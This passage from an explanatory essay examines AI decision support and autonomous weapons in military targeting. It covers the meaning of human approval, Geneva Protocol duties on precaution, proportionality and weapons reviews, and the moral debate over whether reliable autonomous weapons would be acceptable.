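Approval also lets a person stop the operation if the whole list looks strange, which nobody can do with a weapon that has no radio link. It slows the pace of attacks, so an error spreads more slowly. It also makes somebody responsible, although it is hard to blame an officer for missing an error that nobody could have found in 20 seconds.

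The distinction between decision support and autonomous weapons is therefore useful but too simple. A better test is whether someone with independent information has enough time to stop a wrong attack. By that standard, some decision support is much like an autonomous weapon. Anthropic's contract terms did not address this problem, because they allowed Claude to help analyse intelligence for operations in which people made the final decision.

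### What the law of armed conflict requires

No treaty states how often a weapon may fail. The law places duties on the people who plan and order attacks, and a system's reliability affects whether they have met those duties.

The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. They must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. If they are unsure whether a building such as a school or a house is in military use, they must presume that it is civilian. Britain has joined the protocol, while the United States has not joined but accepts some similar duties.

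States generally take "feasible" to mean practicable in the circumstances at the time, including military ones. Spending half an hour checking a fixed site is usually feasible in the months before a war, but may be impossible when a missile is seconds away. Faster software does not make a slow check less feasible. If commanders choose to attack 1,000 targets on the first day when they could have checked only 300 properly, they are partly responsible for the lack of time.

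Test results also affect what an officer can reasonably believe. An officer who knows that a model mislabels 15 percent of smoky pictures has a weak excuse for relying on its label alone in a burning city. If nobody has tested the model in smoke, the officer may not realize that it makes these errors. The state could have run the test, so it then has a weaker claim to have taken every feasible precaution.

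Another rule prohibits attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Suppose 2 percent of the targets on a list are civilian buildings, each with 50 people inside. On average, each strike would kill one civilian by mistake, in addition to any the planners already foresee. An officer might accept that for an important target, but over 1,000 strikes it adds up to about 1,000 deaths, and officers who judge each strike separately may never consider the total. Without an estimate of the error rate, they can't take these deaths into account.

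The protocol also requires states to review new weapons before adopting them, to determine whether international law would prohibit their use in some or all circumstances. The United States conducts such reviews under its own policy. Reviewers need to know how a weapon will behave when used as expected, because the law bans weapons that no one can direct at a specific military target. They can approve an autonomous weapon for the open sea but prohibit its use in cities if its behaviour there is unpredictable.

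Learned systems make these reviews harder. A new model can change which targets a weapon attacks without changing how the weapon looks, so a review of the old version may no longer apply. Lawyers also disagree about whether decision-support software counts as a weapon or method of warfare that requires a review. If it does not, a state could closely review a new drone but never legally review software like Maven, which helps choose the targets for thousands of strikes.

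### Would a reliable weapon be acceptable?

Amodei's objection would disappear if the systems became reliable enough and had proper safeguards. Human Rights Watch and other campaigners against autonomous weapons would still object. They argue that a machine can't understand the value of a human life, and that letting it decide whom to kill treats people as data to process. Some religious thinkers agree. Pope Francis told the leaders of the G7 countries in June 2024 that no machine should ever choose to take a human life, and a group of Catholic theologians and ethicists filed *Amicus Brief (Catholic Theologians)* (2026) in support of Anthropic's case.

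Campaigners also worry about responsibility. A commander who makes an honest and reasonable mistake has usually not committed a war crime. If a weapon that passed its tests then kills civilians in a way nobody could have predicted, a court may have no individual to convict, although the state can still be liable. Better reliability would make such cases rarer but would not settle who is responsible when they occur.

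The main reply is that victims have more interest in staying alive than in who or what made the decision. If a machine killed half as many civilians as soldiers would, refusing to use it on moral grounds would lead to more civilian deaths. Artillery shells and missiles do not understand the value of life either. Campaigners can answer that a person chooses where to aim a shell, while an autonomous weapon makes part of that choice itself.

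How much weight this difference deserves is a moral question that tests cannot settle, but they can show the consequences of each position. Someone who thinks machines should never choose whom to kill ought to know how many more people might die if militaries follow that principle. If someone cares only about the number of deaths, they need evidence that the machine would cause fewer.
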